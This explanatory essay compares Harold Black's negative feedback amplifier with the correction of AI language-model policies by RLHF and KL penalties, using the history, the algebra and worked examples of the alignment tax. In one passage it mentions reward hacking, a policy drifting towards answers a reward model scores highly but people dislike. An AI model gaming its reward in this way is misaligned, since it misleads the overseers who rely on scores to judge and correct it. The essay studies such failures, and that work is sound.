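# Negative feedback as a model for correcting learned policies: what Black's amplifier does and does not explain

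## Black's amplifier and the correction of learned policies

A negative feedback amplifier is an electronic amplifier that subtracts part of its output from its input. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised it in 1927 to reduce distortion in long-distance telephone calls. The subtraction makes the circuit amplify less but reproduce the signal far more faithfully. Developers of AI systems sometimes report a trade-off that looks much like this one. When they train a system to behave more as they intended, unwanted behaviour becomes rarer, but scores on some tasks drop. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on the details of both cases.

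### Small errors on long lines

A telephone signal weakens as it travels along a wire. Telegraph companies had solved the same problem decades earlier with relay stations, where the weak incoming pulse closed a switch and a battery sent out a fresh one. Guarnieri (2017), in *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More*, explains that telephone companies could not do the same because a voice signal is a continuously varying wave, which no relay can regenerate. They had to amplify the wave itself, along with any errors it had picked up on the way.

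The gain of an amplifier is its output divided by its input. An ideal amplifier would have the same gain for every signal at all times, but the gain of 1920s vacuum tubes drifted with the supply voltage, the temperature and the age of the tube, as Kline describes in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* (1993). Their gain also varied with the size of the signal, so the output was never quite an enlarged copy of the input. This second fault adds frequencies that were not in the input. For example, tones at 10 and 14 kilohertz also produce faint tones at 6 and 18 kilohertz (twice one frequency minus the other). Black calls these added frequencies "modulation products" in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (1934).

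They mattered because the Bell System wanted to send several conversations down one pair of wires, each shifted to its own frequency band and all passing through the same amplifiers. A stray tone from one conversation could land in the band of another. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, a 1977 interview, Black recalled that the leakage could come through as intelligible speech, and that AT&T, the parent company, thought telephone calls ought to be private. He also said he had come to count as distortion anything in the output that was not a replica of the input, a definition that covers drifting gain as well as stray tones.

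A line across the United States needed many amplifiers in series. Black at first assumed that their distortions would add up like random errors, in proportion to the square root of the number of amplifiers, so that a hundred would produce ten times as much distortion as one. In 1921 Ralph Hartley, a colleague in the research department, explained that the most troublesome kind of distortion grows in direct proportion to the number of amplifiers, so a hundred would produce a hundred times as much.

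Engineers state ratios like these in decibels. MathWorld's *Decibel* defines the figure as ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of powers, or twenty times the logarithm of a ratio of amplitudes, since power is proportional to the square of amplitude. So 40 decibels means a factor of 100 in amplitude and 10,000 in power, and 60 decibels means 1,000 in amplitude and a million in power. In a string of a thousand amplifiers, each one would need 60 decibels less distortion than an amplifier that was good enough by itself. Black spent months with Mervin Kelly, who ran the company's tube research, trying to build a tube that linear, and they gave up.

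### An amplifier with gain to spare

According to Kline, a 1923 lecture by the engineer Charles Steinmetz prompted Black to restate the problem. Black would let the tubes distort and remove the distortion afterwards. His first circuit reduced the output to the size of the input and subtracted the input, which left only the distortion. A second amplifier then enlarged the distortion so that it could be subtracted from the output. The circuit worked in the laboratory but would have been impractical in service, because the cancellation depended on the amplifiers holding their gains exactly. Black told his ETHW interviewer that somebody had to reset the filament current every hour and the battery voltage every six hours.

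Black had the better idea on 2 August 1927, on the ferry across the Hudson to work, and sketched it on a page of that morning's *New York Times*. His design uses an amplifier with much more gain than the line needs. A simple network of passive parts, which do not amplify and hardly change with voltage, returns a fixed share of the output to the input. The circuit subtracts this share from the incoming signal, and the tubes amplify only the difference. If the tubes add distortion, a share of it returns to the input with its sign reversed. The tubes amplify this reversed copy, which then cancels most of the distortion.

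The subtraction reduces speech and distortion alike, but an engineer can restore the speech by sending in a stronger signal. This does not restore the distortion, because distortion arises inside the amplifier and depends on the size of the output, which is no larger than it was before the subtraction. The amplifier's spare gain makes this possible. The remaining gain depends almost entirely on the passive network rather than the tubes.

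Feedback was not new. Guarnieri lists James Watt's governor of 1788, which kept a steam engine at a steady speed, and a Greek water clock of the third century BCE. In 1924, two other AT&T researchers, Friis and Jensen, had noticed that stray feedback inside a tube could lower its amplification, but they treated this as a nuisance to neutralise. In *Feedback Amplifiers*, an article for the laboratory's own magazine, Black (1934) reports the general opinion that an engineer who gave up gain in this way got nothing worthwhile in return. Black discovered that what he calls "simply throwing away some gain" brought large benefits, provided the amplifier had enough gain to begin with.

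*Harold S. Black and the Negative Feedback Amplifier* (Brittain, 1997) reports that Black had a working amplifier by December 1927 and applied for a patent the following August. He did not receive the patent until December 1937. Examiners found published opinions from several countries that such a circuit could not be stable, and the British office asked for a working model, as patent offices do for perpetual-motion machines. Black's side replied with affidavits that seventy of the amplifiers were already running in a telephone building at Morristown, New Jersey.

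*Communication by carrier in cable* (Clark and Kendall, 1933) describes the Morristown field trial, which used a 25-mile loop of underground cable with enough wire pairs and repeaters to make up nine telephone circuits, each 850 miles long. Transmission was satisfactory and interference stayed within bounds. Black's paper followed in January 1934, with seventy amplifiers in tandem as its evidence. The Morristown system never went on sale. *A Carrier Telephone System for Toll Cables*, a later Bell paper, attributes this to general economic conditions, which had delayed any need for more long-distance lines, and reports that the company applied the system's principles to its existing cables.

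### Correcting a learned policy

A policy is the learned rule a model or agent uses to turn an input into an output, or a situation into an action. A robot's policy maps camera input to motor movements. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible next word after any stretch of text, and the model writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities.

Training on a large body of text produces a policy that has learned many facts but behaves oddly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the uncorrected model Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly gives George W. Bush, but then continues with an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009, which the designers of an assistant would not want. A policy's deviation is the difference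 between what it does and what its designers intended. It is the counterpart of distortion in Black's broad sense, which covered every departure from the output an amplifier should have produced.

Developers reduce deviation in stages, usually starting with fine-tuning on examples. People write prompts and good answers to them, and further training makes similar answers more probable. This works less well where a good answer is hard to specify. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of "helpful", a word that nobody has formally defined, although people can rate how helpful an answer is.

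Reinforcement learning from ratings uses that ability. The policy produces an answer, an overseer scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The overseer can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so developers commonly use a reward model instead, a second network that predicts how people would rate an output. To train one, they generate two answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and adjust the network until the preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73 per cent of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change as a move from reward functions that engineers write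 by hand to models of preference that a network learns.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. All the leading laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, although Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a variant in which a second AI system, rather than a person, judges the outputs against a written set of principles.

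A policy trained hard enough on ratings alone can drift into answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not like, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore keep a copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference policy, and penalise the new one for moving away from it. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) states that the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking and preserve the model's language ability.

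The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference policy complies with a dangerous request half the time and refuses half the time. A corrected policy that complies one time in ten is 0.37 nats away from it. A policy that always refuses is 0.69 nats away, and an unchanged policy is at zero.

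The KL weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ lets the ratings move the policy further from its earlier version, so a small λ means strong correction. Many papers, including *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), write this weight as β. Black also used β, for his feedback path, but the shared letter is a coincidence, so this report uses λ for the KL weight to avoid confusion.

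### Is lost performance the price?

Training that corrects a model, making it safer or closer to what its designers intended, can also reduce its task performance. This loss is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term a little more broadly, to include the trouble of implementing a safety technique as well as the damage to general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax.

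The evidence does not support defining the "tax" as unavoidable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats it as a family of trade-offs that appear under particular training and testing conditions, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must be sacrificed for the other. Correction can even make a model more useful, whereas negative feedback never raises an amplifier's gain. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that RLHF for helpfulness makes a raw model, which often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly, easier to use.

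Black's amplifier gave up gain to achieve fidelity, and correcting a learned policy may or may not require a similar loss of task performance. If it does, a developer should expect the loss, build in spare capability to make up for it, and be suspicious of any correction that causes no such loss. If it doesn't, the loss is a side effect that better methods might remove, and a model that has become worse at its tasks has not necessarily become more faithful.

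*When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work linking control engineering and language models. It notes that recent reviews of RLHF describe human preferences as a closed-loop signal, meaning that the system's output affects the correction it receives next. Watt's governor also works this way, but Black's trade-off requires a more specific arrangement, and no published work appears to have compared that arrangement with policy training part by part. The pairings below are therefore proposals, each with a reason for doubt.

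| In Black's amplifier | Proposed counterpart | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes with spare gain | The policy before correction, with its capabilities | Gain is a single ratio; capability covers many different tasks |
| Distortion | Deviation | The input is a standard for the output; intended behaviour exists nowhere as a signal |
| Passive feedback network | The overseer | The network is steadier than the tubes; an overseer may be no more reliable than the policy |
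| Subtraction at the input | Adjustment of the weights | The circuit subtracts all the time; training changes the weights and then stops |
| Gain given up | Alignment tax | Some correction improves performance |

The amplifier would be a fair model if three conditions held. The first is that both systems have the same parts, which means each counterpart must do the same job in the loop, not just have a similar name. The last two rows of the table already look weak by this standard. Some systems measure and adjust a model's behaviour while it is in use, and this run-time correction is closer to Black's circuit than training is.

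For Black's amplifier to be a fair model, the same quantitative relation must also hold for policies. Black reduced distortion by roughly one decibel for each decibel of gain he gave up, at the same output. The last condition matters because turning an amplifier down also reduces its distortion, just as training a chatbot to refuse most requests reduces its harmful answers. Black did something harder, since the line still carried the call at full strength. For policies, the equivalent would be a predictable rate between performance lost and deviation removed, among policies that still do their work. There is no such rate if deviation often falls without a loss of performance, or if performance often falls without a reduction in deviation.

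An amplifier with feedback breaks into oscillation, which engineers call singing, if the returned signal arrives so far out of step that it reinforces the input. A fault in the feedback network passes into the output almost undiminished, and feedback cannot get more power out of a tube than the tube can deliver. Plausible equivalents in training are ratings that lag behind the policy they are meant to correct, overseers with mistaken judgement, and tasks beyond the model's ability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that RLHF relies on raters recognising good work and on the reward model representing them faithfully. Either assumption can be false. Training might fail for these reasons even if it has nothing like the rate at which Black's amplifier trades gain for lower distortion. The amplifier would then be a decent guide to how correction fails, though a poor one to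 what must be given up for it.

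## How feedback exchanges gain for lower distortion

The gain that Black's circuit gives up and the distortion it removes both follow from one equation. Let x be the input and y the output. The open-loop gain, A, is the output divided by the input without feedback. The feedback fraction, β, is the share of the output that the passive network returns to be subtracted from the input. The tubes also add distortion, d, which for simplicity is assumed to enter at the output.

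### The closed-loop equation

The circuit subtracts βy from x, so the tubes receive x − βy. They multiply this difference by A and add their distortion:

y = A(x − βy) + d

The output appears on both sides because part of it has gone round the loop and come back. Collecting the terms in y gives y(1 + Aβ) = Ax + d, and dividing through gives

y = Ax/(1 + L) + d/(1 + L)

The loop gain, L = Aβ, is the factor by which a signal grows in one trip round the loop. With feedback connected, the amplifier's gain is A/(1 + L), called the closed-loop gain.

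MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems*, a chapter from an electronics textbook, derives the same equation for any disturbance that enters at the output. Black wrote 1 − μβ where modern books write 1 + L, because he counted the reversal of sign as part of the product μβ. His μ is the gain of the tubes. Both μ and β are complex numbers, which represent how much the circuit changes a wave's size and how far it shifts the wave in time.

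Suppose A is 10,000 and β is 0.01. The loop gain is then 100, and the closed-loop gain is 10,000/101, or 99.0. If the tubes age and A falls by 20 per cent to 8,000, the loop gain drops to 80 and the closed-loop gain becomes 8,000/81, or 98.8, a fall of only about 0.25 per cent.

For small changes, the percentage change in the closed-loop gain is the percentage change in A divided by 1 + L, which gives 0.20 per cent here. The true figure is a little higher because the fall in A also weakens the feedback. When L is large, the closed-loop gain is close to 1/β, so a 1 per cent error in β changes that gain by almost 1 per cent.

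### Restoring the output

Feedback divides both the signal and the distortion by 1 + L. A disturbance of fixed size, such as power-supply hum, therefore stays just as large relative to the signal until a stronger input restores the output.

Without feedback, the amplifier in the worked example turns an input of 1 millivolt into an output of 10 volts with 100 millivolts of distortion, or 1 per cent. With feedback connected and the input unchanged, the output drops to 99 millivolts, which is too low to be useful on the line. Raising the input to 101 millivolts restores the 10 volts. The feedback network then subtracts 100 millivolts from the input, leaving 1 millivolt for the tubes. Since this is the same input they received without feedback, they generate the same 100 millivolts of distortion.

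Feedback reduces the original 100 millivolts of distortion in the output to 0.99 millivolts. The network returns a hundredth of what remains, the circuit reverses its sign, and the tubes amplify it 10,000 times, producing about 99 millivolts that cancel the rest of the original distortion. The cancellation can never be complete, because the loop makes the correction from the distortion that remains.

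Losing gain does not by itself reduce distortion. If an engineer put an attenuator, a device that weakens a signal, in front of the original amplifier and set it to divide the input by 101, the overall gain would again be 99, but the output would be as distorted as the original amplifier's.

| | No feedback | Attenuator at the input | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed for 10 volts of output | 1 mV | 101 mV | 101 mV |
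| Signal that reaches the tubes | 1 mV | 1 mV | 1 mV |
| Distortion in the output | 100 mV | 100 mV | 0.99 mV |
| Loss of overall gain if A falls by 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

Black makes this equal-output comparison in the "Modulation" section of his 1934 paper. He raises the input by the factor 1 − μβ, so that the undistorted signal in the output is the same with and without feedback. He assumes that the distortion the tubes generate depends only on the size of that signal, and concludes that distortion falls by one decibel for each decibel of gain given up to feedback. He admits that this result is approximate. With feedback, the tubes receive some returned distortion along with the signal, so their input differs slightly from their input without feedback.

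Comparing the two amplifiers at the same input would overstate the benefit of feedback, because the feedback amplifier would deliver less output, and tubes distort less at lower output. Engineers already knew they could reduce distortion by running tubes at lower output, but they disliked doing so. *Wave translation system* (Black, 1935), a patent that grew out of Black's 1928 application, reports that distortion became unacceptable long before a tube reached full power. The higher the quality required, the less of the tube's power an engineer could use.

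A little algebra separates the two effects. Boyk and Sussman (2003), in *Small-Signal Distortion in Feedback Amplifiers for Audio*, describe an amplifier whose output contains a term proportional to the square of the signal it receives, a common form of distortion. If the input stays the same, feedback reduces the signal reaching the amplifier by a factor of 1 + L, so the squared term shrinks by (1 + L)². The loop then divides it by 1 + L again. Distortion has fallen by (1 + L)³ and the signal by only 1 + L. (Boyk and Sussman print a square where this derivation gives a cube.)

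In the worked amplifier, the ratio of signal to distortion would therefore improve by about 80 decibels at the same input. Half of that improvement comes from running the amplifier at about a hundredth of its former output, and the attenuator would achieve that half too. Raising the input enough to restore the output removes that half and leaves the 40 decibels due to feedback.

Learned policies have no obvious equivalent of this last step. A telephone engineer can make the incoming speech stronger without changing the tubes. If a corrected model has become worse at its tasks, its developer can train it further or start again from a more capable one, but both change the policy. The closest equivalent of Black's comparison would be to measure deviation in two policies that perform the same tasks equally well.

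### Building in spare gain

Black's design rule follows from the equation. He proposed building an amplifier with a gain "say 40 decibels higher than necessary" and using feedback to remove the excess. The amplifier in the worked example has about that much spare gain, since its open-loop gain is 10,000 and it needs only 99.

The more surplus gain an amplifier has, the more feedback can reduce its distortion, since 1 + L is the open-loop gain divided by the closed-loop gain. An amplifier with an open-loop gain of 198 could also supply a gain of 99, but feedback would only halve its distortion. With an open-loop gain of 99, it would have no spare gain to use for reducing distortion. In his lecture slides *The Feedback Amplifier*, Åström calls gain the "hard-currency" that an engineer can trade for other qualities.

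The exchange was worthwhile because extra gain was easier to obtain than a linear tube. Åström quotes Hendrik Bode, another Bell engineer, who recalled that the dominant problem was distortion in the last tube, where the signal is largest. Extra stages before that tube handle much smaller signals. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same reasoning for audio amplifiers, where a designer can replace an expensive linear output stage with a cheaper one and add an inexpensive low-power stage before it. The amount of extra gain is limited, however, because too much loop gain makes a circuit oscillate.

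The position of the extra gain matters as much as its amount. In his article for the laboratory's magazine, Black compares two amplifiers with the same overall gain, one with feedback and one without. If noise enters at the last stage, feedback improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1 + L. If the same noise enters at the first stage, feedback does not improve the ratio, because the extra gain comes afterwards and amplifies the noise along with the speech. Feedback therefore cannot separate a signal from noise that arrives with it.

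An MIT OpenCourseWare chapter goes further with the same algebra and attributes the improvement to the gain before the disturbance, not to the feedback. The more gain comes before a disturbance, the smaller the disturbance is relative to the signal. The chapter shows this by removing the loop and putting an attenuator after the amplifier. In the worked example, if an amplifier with a gain of 10,000 were followed by a division by 101, a fixed disturbance inside the amplifier would reach the line at the same reduced size as in the feedback circuit.

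Placing an attenuator after the amplifier works in theory, but to put 10 volts on the line, the tubes would have to deliver 1,010 volts to the attenuator. The chapter rejects such designs because large signals overload the amplifier and waste power. The objection is even stronger when distortion grows with the output. The attenuator also doesn't correct drifting gain. With feedback, the tubes deliver only the 10 volts that the line needs, and the spare gain still reduces distortion.

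A second example in the chapter shows how surplus gain corrects for a bad component. The output stage passes nothing until its input exceeds 1 volt. Its gain is one between 1 and 3 volts and a tenth between 3 and 8 volts, where it stops responding. An amplifier with a gain of 1,000 drives this stage, and a network feeds back a tenth of the output. When the stage's own gain drops from one to a tenth, the overall gain drops only from 9.9 to 9.1.

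The loop achieves this by driving the stage harder where it responds less. To raise its output from 2 to 2.5 volts, the stage needs another 5 volts of drive. As the output begins to fall short, the network returns less, the difference at the input grows, and the amplifier supplies the 5 volts. The input has to rise by only 0.055 volts. The chapter describes the drive as "predistorted" because its distortion nearly cancels the stage's own. Beyond 8 volts of drive, the stage's output stops rising and the loop can no longer correct it.

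Black also found a way to reduce distortion without giving up gain. In a circuit from *Wave translation system*, a balanced bridge combines the distorted output with a clean copy of the signal so that the signal cancels and only the distortion is left. An extra tube amplifies this distortion and sends it back through the main tubes, where it arrives equal and opposite to the original distortion. The strongest distortion product is often the second harmonic, at twice the signal's frequency. At outputs up to 30 milliamperes, Black measured it about 90 decibels below the signal with this feedback and about 30 decibels below without the feedback, at practically the same gain.

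Like Black's first distortion-cancelling circuit, this circuit depended on accurate adjustment. But it shows why ordinary feedback reduces gain: the network returns the wanted signal along with the distortion, and the circuit subtracts both. If policies resemble amplifiers in this respect, an alignment tax would arise when correction suppresses wanted behaviour along with unwanted behaviour.

### Measured results

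Black reports that, at full load, the modulation products of his feedback amplifiers were 75 decibels below the signal, compared with only 35 decibels in a conventional amplifier of comparable size. In amplitude, that is about one part in 5,600 rather than one part in 56. An engineer using the design rule would expect this 40-decibel improvement from 40 decibels of spare gain.

Feedback also made the gain steadier. When the tubes' plate voltage rose from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of the feedback amplifiers changed by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1 per cent. In the conventional amplifier it would have changed by about 0.7 decibels, or 8 per cent. These changes add up when many amplifiers in series drift the same way, so the total would be a nuisance with feedback amplifiers but would make the circuit unusable with conventional ones.

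The best evidence for the decibel-for-decibel exchange comes from another amplifier, in which Black increased the feedback step by step while holding the wanted output at 20 milliamperes. The harmonics fell by one decibel for each decibel of gain he gave up, over a range of 65 decibels. With 60 decibels of feedback, the harmonic currents were a thousandth of what they had been without it. In a three-stage amplifier, however, Black found that the reduction in harmonics did not exactly equal the reduction in gain.

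Feedback can steady the gain by much more than the exchange rate suggests. In the amplifiers for the Morristown trial, it made the gain more than a thousand times steadier at frequencies between 20 and 25 kilohertz, although it lowered the gain by less than 35 decibels, a factor of about 56. Black calculated that the gain would be perfectly steady near 23 kilohertz. This happens because, when the returned wave is out of step by a certain amount, a small change in the tubes' gain shifts the output slightly in time but barely changes its size.

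### Why the exchange is only approximate

Black himself had identified one source of error, the distortion that returns to the input. Boyk and Sussman simulated its effects. They began with a transistor amplifier whose only distortion was the squared term, and gave it two tones at frequencies of 3 and 5, in arbitrary units. Without feedback, the output contained exactly four stray frequencies: the second harmonics at 6 and 10, the difference at 2, and the sum at 8.

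They then added a small amount of feedback, about 1.8 decibels, and redesigned the amplifier to keep its overall gain the same. All four stray tones weakened by about 2.5 decibels, but many new ones appeared, the strongest about 80 decibels below the signal and another group around 120 decibels below.

The new tones arise because distortion travels round the loop. For example, the second harmonic at 6 returns to the input and mixes with the original tone at 5, producing new tones at 1 and 11, which then return and mix again. Total distortion still falls, so Black's main conclusion holds, but feedback changes which tones the distortion contains.

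The complicated products also grow fastest when the signal gets stronger. When Boyk and Sussman raised both input tones by 12 decibels, the stray tone at 2 rose by 24 decibels and those at 17 and 19 rose by 60. They speculate that listeners might hear such products as a faint noise that follows the music, but their calculations used idealised transistors and they did not test listeners. In practice, a single figure for total distortion can improve while the number of different distortion products increases.

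A real amplifier's gain varies with frequency, so L does too. Desoer (1962), in *Nonlinear Distortion in Feedback Amplifiers*, compares a feedback amplifier with an open-loop one that has the same gain and the same output device. If gain does not vary with frequency, feedback divides the distortion by 1 + L, as Black had concluded. For gain that does vary, Desoer works out the conditions under which feedback divides each frequency in the distortion by the value of 1 + L at that frequency. The gain lost at the frequency of the speech may therefore be a poor guide to how much a harmonic has shrunk.

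Even this correction is not always enough. *Distortion in Feedback Amplifiers* (1955), a Bell paper whose method engineers later used to design a coaxial-cable system, shows that some distortion products also depend on the feedback at other frequencies. For instance, tones at 10 and 14 kilohertz can produce a stray tone at 6 kilohertz in two steps. The amplifier generates the second harmonic of the 10-kilohertz tone, at 20 kilohertz. That harmonic travels around the feedback loop and mixes with the 14-kilohertz tone, producing a tone at the difference between them, 6 kilohertz. To predict the stray tone, an engineer would need to know the feedback at both 6 and 20 kilohertz, even if the telephone system carried no conversation at either frequency.

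## How a training penalty reduces unwanted behaviour

Black's formula comes from following a signal around a circuit. The nearest equivalent for policies comes from finding the policy that would do best if training with a penalty worked perfectly. Comparing the two formulas means little unless their terms refer to similar things, so the comparison has to begin with what each term refers to.

### Matching the parts

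| Amplifier | Correction of a policy | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes, which amplify and distort | The policy, which produces good and deviating outputs | Fairly well |
| Feedback network, which returns a fixed share of the output | The overseer, which scores each output | Loosely: a score is a judgement of the output, not a sample of it |
| Subtraction, which changes the signal entering the tubes | The weight update, which changes the policy | Loosely: the electronic equivalent would be rebuilding the tubes |
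| Loop gain, L | Strength of correction, 1/λ | Loosely: an engineer can measure L on the circuit, while λ is a setting in the training objective |
| Gain | Benchmark accuracy, reward earned, or the range of problems solvable in many tries | Unclear: the three candidates can move in different directions |

The measure chosen in the last row determines what counts as a loss from correction. Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a policy gets right, is the most familiar candidate, but it covers only the skills on the test. Reward is an awkward measure because training tries to raise it, so a successful correction increases reward, whereas feedback always lowered Black's gain. Reward can stand in for gain only where the task has its own score, such as points in a game, which developers can count separately from any penalty.

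Researchers measure the range of problems a policy can solve with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries. Suppose one method solves half the problems on a test and a different method solves the other half. A policy that picks a method at random on each try has an accuracy of 50 per cent, but in ten tries it solves 99.9 per cent of the problems. If training narrows the policy to the first method, its accuracy is still 50 per cent, but it now solves only half the problems however many tries it gets. Accuracy therefore doesn't show that training has halved the range of problems the policy can solve.

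### Where control engineers see a loop

Control engineers call the system they control the plant. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model in RLHF as the plant. In this description, the reward model supplies the feedback signal, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses that signal to change the plant's internal parameters. *When control meets large language models* describes RLHF in much the same way, with human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller.

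Yet Rodríguez Abella and colleagues also call the training of a neural network "an open-loop control design problem", meaning one without feedback. The two descriptions are compatible because they define time differently. In the open-loop description, time runs through the layers of the network, and the weights of each layer steer the data towards the right output. The same weights have to steer every input, and they do not adjust to the progress of any particular one. In the RLHF description, time runs from one round of training to the next, and the scores from one round change the weights for the following one.

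Black's circuit corrects a signal as it passes through, whereas RLHF repeatedly scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights during training. Once training ends, no feedback loop remains to correct the model's outputs.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) wants researchers to rebuild alignment on formal control theory. Perrier objects that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models. For example, red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, can show that a model was safe under the conditions they tried, but not under others. Control engineers, by contrast, can often prove that a system will stay within set limits. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to social governance, so that researchers can say where each control acts and how it affects the others.

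Perrier illustrates the proposal with a small model in which each training step changes the weights by a chosen amount plus random noise. A behaviour score, such as toxicity, is a fixed weighted sum of those weights plus more noise, and the aim is to keep the score near a target. Control theory has standard methods for choosing the updates in such a system, but these methods require knowing how much each weight contributes to the score. Perrier's model assumes that these contributions are known and never change. In a large language model, the effect of one weight depends on the others, so its contribution is not fixed.

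Perrier acknowledges the main objection, that methods requiring a full internal model are infeasible for systems like these. Perrier replies that stochastic control, the branch of control theory that deals with randomness, can represent the uncertainty explicitly. This may be a good way to frame the problem, but it does not yet provide the guarantees that make control theory attractive.

Chang and Geng (2026) make a more modest claim in *RAudit*. They regulate how one AI system criticises the reasoning of others with a standard industrial controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They concede that language model agents are not linear, time-invariant systems. A linear system responds twice as strongly to twice the input, and a time-invariant one responds tomorrow as it does today. The agents are also random and have a very large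 number of internal variables, so Chang and Geng call their controller an approximation and defend it by its results. The simple version of Black's equation assumes a constant gain, so applying it to policies requires the same concession.

### The best policy under a penalty

A formula for policies does not need linearity. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, let π₀(y) be its probability under the reference policy, and let r(y) be the overseer's score. Most RLHF as of 2026 includes a KL penalty, according to Lambert. The objective is to maximise the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

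Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Both sums run over all possible outputs. The first term rewards high-scoring outputs, and the second makes it costly to change their probabilities.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to one, and a constant c enforces this condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

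r(y) − λ(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + c = 0

Rearranging this shows that ln π(y) equals ln π₀(y) + r(y)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The corrected policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the output's score.

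Lambert derives the same formula in a different way, by rewriting the objective as a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between the policy and the policy given by the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so any other policy scores lower.

Developers cannot calculate this optimum for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they approximate it instead, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and limits the size of each update. Errors can come from the reward model, the sampling, or the way the algorithm divides credit for a score among the words in a response, so the trained model may differ from the optimum given by the formula.

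### A worked case

Suppose the reference policy deviates 10 per cent of the time, and the overseer scores good outputs 0 and deviating outputs −1. With λ at 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of a deviating output by exp(−2), or 0.135, which turns 0.1 into 0.0135. The weight on good outputs stays at 0.9. Dividing 0.0135 by the total, 0.9135, gives a deviation rate of about 1.5 per cent.

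| KL weight, λ | Deviation | Distance from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.026 nats |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.061 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.075% | 0.101 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.1053 nats |
| Complete removal | 0 | 0.1054 nats |

The distance reaches its upper limit, a KL divergence of 0.105 nats, when all the deviating outputs are removed. Each of the other outputs, which made up 90 per cent of the total, then becomes more likely by a factor of 1/0.9, and the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that factor.

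Training cannot completely remove unwanted behaviour at any λ above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every output that the reference policy could produce. Similarly, negative feedback in an amplifier reduces distortion but never removes it completely.

Feedback divides distortion by 1 + L, so doubling a large loop gain L roughly halves the remaining distortion. The penalty instead divides the odds of deviation by exp(1/λ), so doubling 1/λ squares the divisor. For example, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the divisor from 7.4 to about 55.

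That contrast is less informative than it looks, because L and 1/λ both measure how strongly the designer has chosen to correct, and rescaling either could make the curves match. Rescaling does not change how much each system gives up for a given reduction. The policy's deviation fell from 10 to 0.075 per cent, a factor of about 134. An amplifier has to give up 42.5 decibels of gain to reduce distortion by the same factor, and each further tenfold reduction requires giving up another 20 decibels, without limit. The policy has moved 0.101 nats, and removing the rest of the deviation would take less than 0.005 more.

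However, nats measure how far the policy has moved, not how much worse it has become at its tasks, although this distance can help predict what a model will forget. The formula shows how correction affects good outputs. Suppose 60 per cent of outputs are correct answers, 30 per cent are harmless wrong answers, and the remaining 10 per cent deviate. With λ at 0.5, correct answers rise to 65.7 per cent, so accuracy improves, and harmless wrong answers rise to 32.8 per cent. The ratio between them stays at two to one because they have the same score.

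A training penalty differs from negative feedback, which reduces speech and distortion alike. Training works only to the extent that the overseer can tell good outputs from bad. If the overseer penalised every output equally, the same factor would multiply every probability, the normalising constant Z would cancel it, and the policy would not change.

The bridge circuit in Black's patent, which fed back only the distortion, is a better electrical model of this ideal. That circuit needed accurate adjustment, and the ideal correction of a policy similarly depends on accurate scores. It also depends on being able to change one output's probability without disturbing the rest.

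### How good outputs suffer

Because overseers make mistakes, a penalty can lower accuracy. Suppose that in the last example the overseer mistakes a third of the correct answers for deviation, perhaps because they discuss a dangerous subject for a legitimate reason, and gives them the same score of −1. With λ at 0.5, accuracy then falls from 60 to 57.7 per cent instead of rising to 65.7. This loss resembles Black's loss of gain, but an overseer who made fewer mistakes would reduce it, whereas Black lost the same amount of gain however well he built the feedback network.

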